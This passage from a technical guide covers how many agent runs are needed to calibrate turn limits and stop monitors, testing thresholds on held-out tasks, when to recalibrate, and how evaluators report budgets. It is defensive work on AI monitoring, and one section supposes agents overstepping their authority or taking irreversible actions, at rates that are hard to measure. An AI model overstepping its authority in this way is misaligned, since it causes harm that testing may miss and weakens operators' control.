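With an error of that size, failure predictions made for Claude Opus 4.6 with 95% confidence would be right only about 84% of the time. The errors may be specific to one benchmark, since they did not reappear on TerminalBench, where the predictor made no success predictions for GPT-5 mini. Cao's results suggest that a threshold will often work for a new model, but that an operator can't know without testing it.

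### How many runs are enough

Suppose a limit or monitor would stop a share q of all successful runs. The chance that it stops none of n successful test runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest false-stop rate that the test leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

This formula gives the same minimum as Ruan and colleagues: about 300 successful runs, with no false stops, to support a false-stop rate under 1% with 95% confidence. They had about 114 successful runs, which can't support a claim below about 2.6%, however good the monitor is. Thirty runs would support only "under 10%". The table shows roughly how many successful runs an operator needs when the rule does make some false stops.

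| False stops in the test | To support "under 5%" | "Under 2%" | "Under 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 90 | 240 | 470 |
| 3 | 150 | 390 | 770 |

StopLoss's 90 calibration runs were too few to guarantee its 5% target. A threshold that stops 4 of 90 successful runs could have a false-stop rate of almost 10% on new runs, even if they are of the same kind. The rate on Pro was much higher, at 27.8%, so the small sample was not the main problem there.

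The same calculation can justify a turn limit. If an operator collects 300 successful runs without a limit and then sets the limit at the length of the longest run, it should stop fewer than 1% of successes. A shorter limit can cut off at most 8 of the 300 runs if the operator wants to claim that it stops under 5% of successes. If it cut off 15, the best estimate would be 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

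Only successful runs count toward these numbers. An agent that succeeds half the time needs about 600 runs to produce 300 successes, and one that succeeds 10% of the time needs about 3,000. At $2 a run, those would cost $1,200 and $6,000. Operators can often collect the data from ordinary work if they raise the limit while collecting it. Someone with only a few dozen runs can't justify a tight limit and should choose a loose one.

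Repeated runs of the same task also provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. If 300 successes come from only 10 tasks, they are good evidence of how the agent performs on those tasks but leave its performance on a new task largely uncertain.

### Held-out tasks

The tasks used to test a threshold should be different from those used to choose it. If an operator tries many limits and keeps the one that works best on 50 tasks, that limit will partly fit the quirks of those tasks, so it will perform better on them than on new work.

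Ruan and colleagues divided their data by task, so that all runs of a task fell in the same group. They used 20% of tasks to set thresholds, 20% to choose among 46,656 combinations of settings, and 60% for the final test. For a formal guarantee, they recommend fixing the chosen rule and testing it once on new data. If the rule fails that test, it is not used to stop any runs.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives similar advice for automated tests. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning settings on the same data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70-80% of the items for tuning and 20-30% for the final evaluation. Estimating a false-stop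 rate may require a larger final set, because 20% of a 100-task benchmark is only 20 tasks.

New tasks are still an easy test if they come from a familiar source. StopLoss's false-stop rate on Pro was measured on tasks that were new to the monitor and came from different repositories. An operator who expects new kinds of work should hold out whole categories for testing, such as all tasks from one customer or in one programming language.

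### Evidence for each purpose

An operator who wants to save money needs to measure the figures in the continue-or-stop rule on their own tasks. Replaying old runs is a cheap way to compare limits that the agent won't see. If the agent will see the limit, the operator should also run a live trial that assigns tasks to limits at random.

An evaluator measuring capability needs the share of runs stopped by the proposed limit and a success curve that extends well past it. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau in the curve may come from a turn cap or a timeout. In the example run from the first section, 100 turns use about 10 million tokens. If an evaluator raised the token limit to 50 million but kept a 100-turn cap, the curve would flatten at about 10 million tokens however capable the agent was. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing model generations across the same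 wide range of budgets.

To justify a threshold meant to prevent harm, the operator needs evidence that success rates don't provide. The evidence has to show that incidents become more frequent per turn as a run gets longer, or that an early mistake does more damage the longer the run continues.

Such evidence requires a lot of data because incidents are rare. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority on 0.1% of turns before turn 50 and 0.2% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 24,000 turns from each half, or 480 runs of 100 turns. If incidents were 100 times rarer, the evaluator would need 48,000 runs. Runs that last 100 turns may also involve harder or riskier tasks than short ones. The fairest test would give agents the same work either as one long run or as several short ones, and compare total incidents.

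The formula for false stops applies here too. If 300 runs produce no serious incident, the rate could still be 1% per run. An operator who can't tolerate one incident in 10,000 runs would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to rule out that rate. Testing alone will therefore rarely justify letting an agent take irreversible actions for a given number of turns. Reviewing each such action beforehand doesn't depend on an estimate of the incident rate.

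### When to recalibrate

A new model is the clearest reason to measure again, because it changes the chance of success, the number of turns and the price. New kinds of tasks, new instructions or tools, and changes to compaction can all change run lengths. So can a software update that changes how turns are counted, as an update to Anthropic's kit did in 2026. A price change alone doesn't require new runs, since the operator can apply the new price to the old data. Ruan and colleagues say that when the type of work changes, a monitor needs both retraining and a new threshold, based on new runs with known outcomes.

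Once a limit is in force, the operator no longer sees what would have happened beyond it. The operator can find out by letting a small random share of runs continue. In the invented example, continuing past turn 150 costs about $3 a run. If 60 runs chosen at random from those that reach the limit all go on to fail, probably fewer than 5% of stopped runs would have succeeded. A success would then have to be worth at least $60 to justify continuing, which supports the limit if a success is worth $50. If several of the 60 succeed, the limit is probably too low. This check would cost about $180.

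### Guidance on reporting limits

Official guidance on agent limits is at an early stage. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announced a draft of a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The guide covers tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. The announcement doesn't mention limits on how long an agent may run.

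NAAIMES gives advice on choosing and reporting test settings but doesn't recommend any particular limit. It treats agent evaluations as outside its scope, though it says that many of its practices apply to them. It advises evaluators to record all the settings of a test, report how much reasoning effort the model was allowed, run several trials per item and give the uncertainty of each result. It leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice.

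*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes the most specific recommendations. The paper recommends that evaluators state the unit and size of the budget, specify whether the agent is told about it, and report runs that exhaust the budget separately from failures. It also recommends counting safe stops, where the agent ends a run or asks for help, as a separate outcome. Of the 102 evaluations it surveyed, 90 didn't specify whether the agent was told its budget, and 79 combined exhausted budgets with failures. The evaluations used 17 different units for their budgets.

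An evaluator could meet most of these requests in a few lines. For example, they could state that each run had a limit of 2 million tokens, counting input again at every call, that the agent wasn't told about the limit, and that no other limit ended a run. They could then give the shares of runs that solved the task, got it wrong, or were stopped at the limit, so that readers could work out bounds on what the score would have been without the limit.
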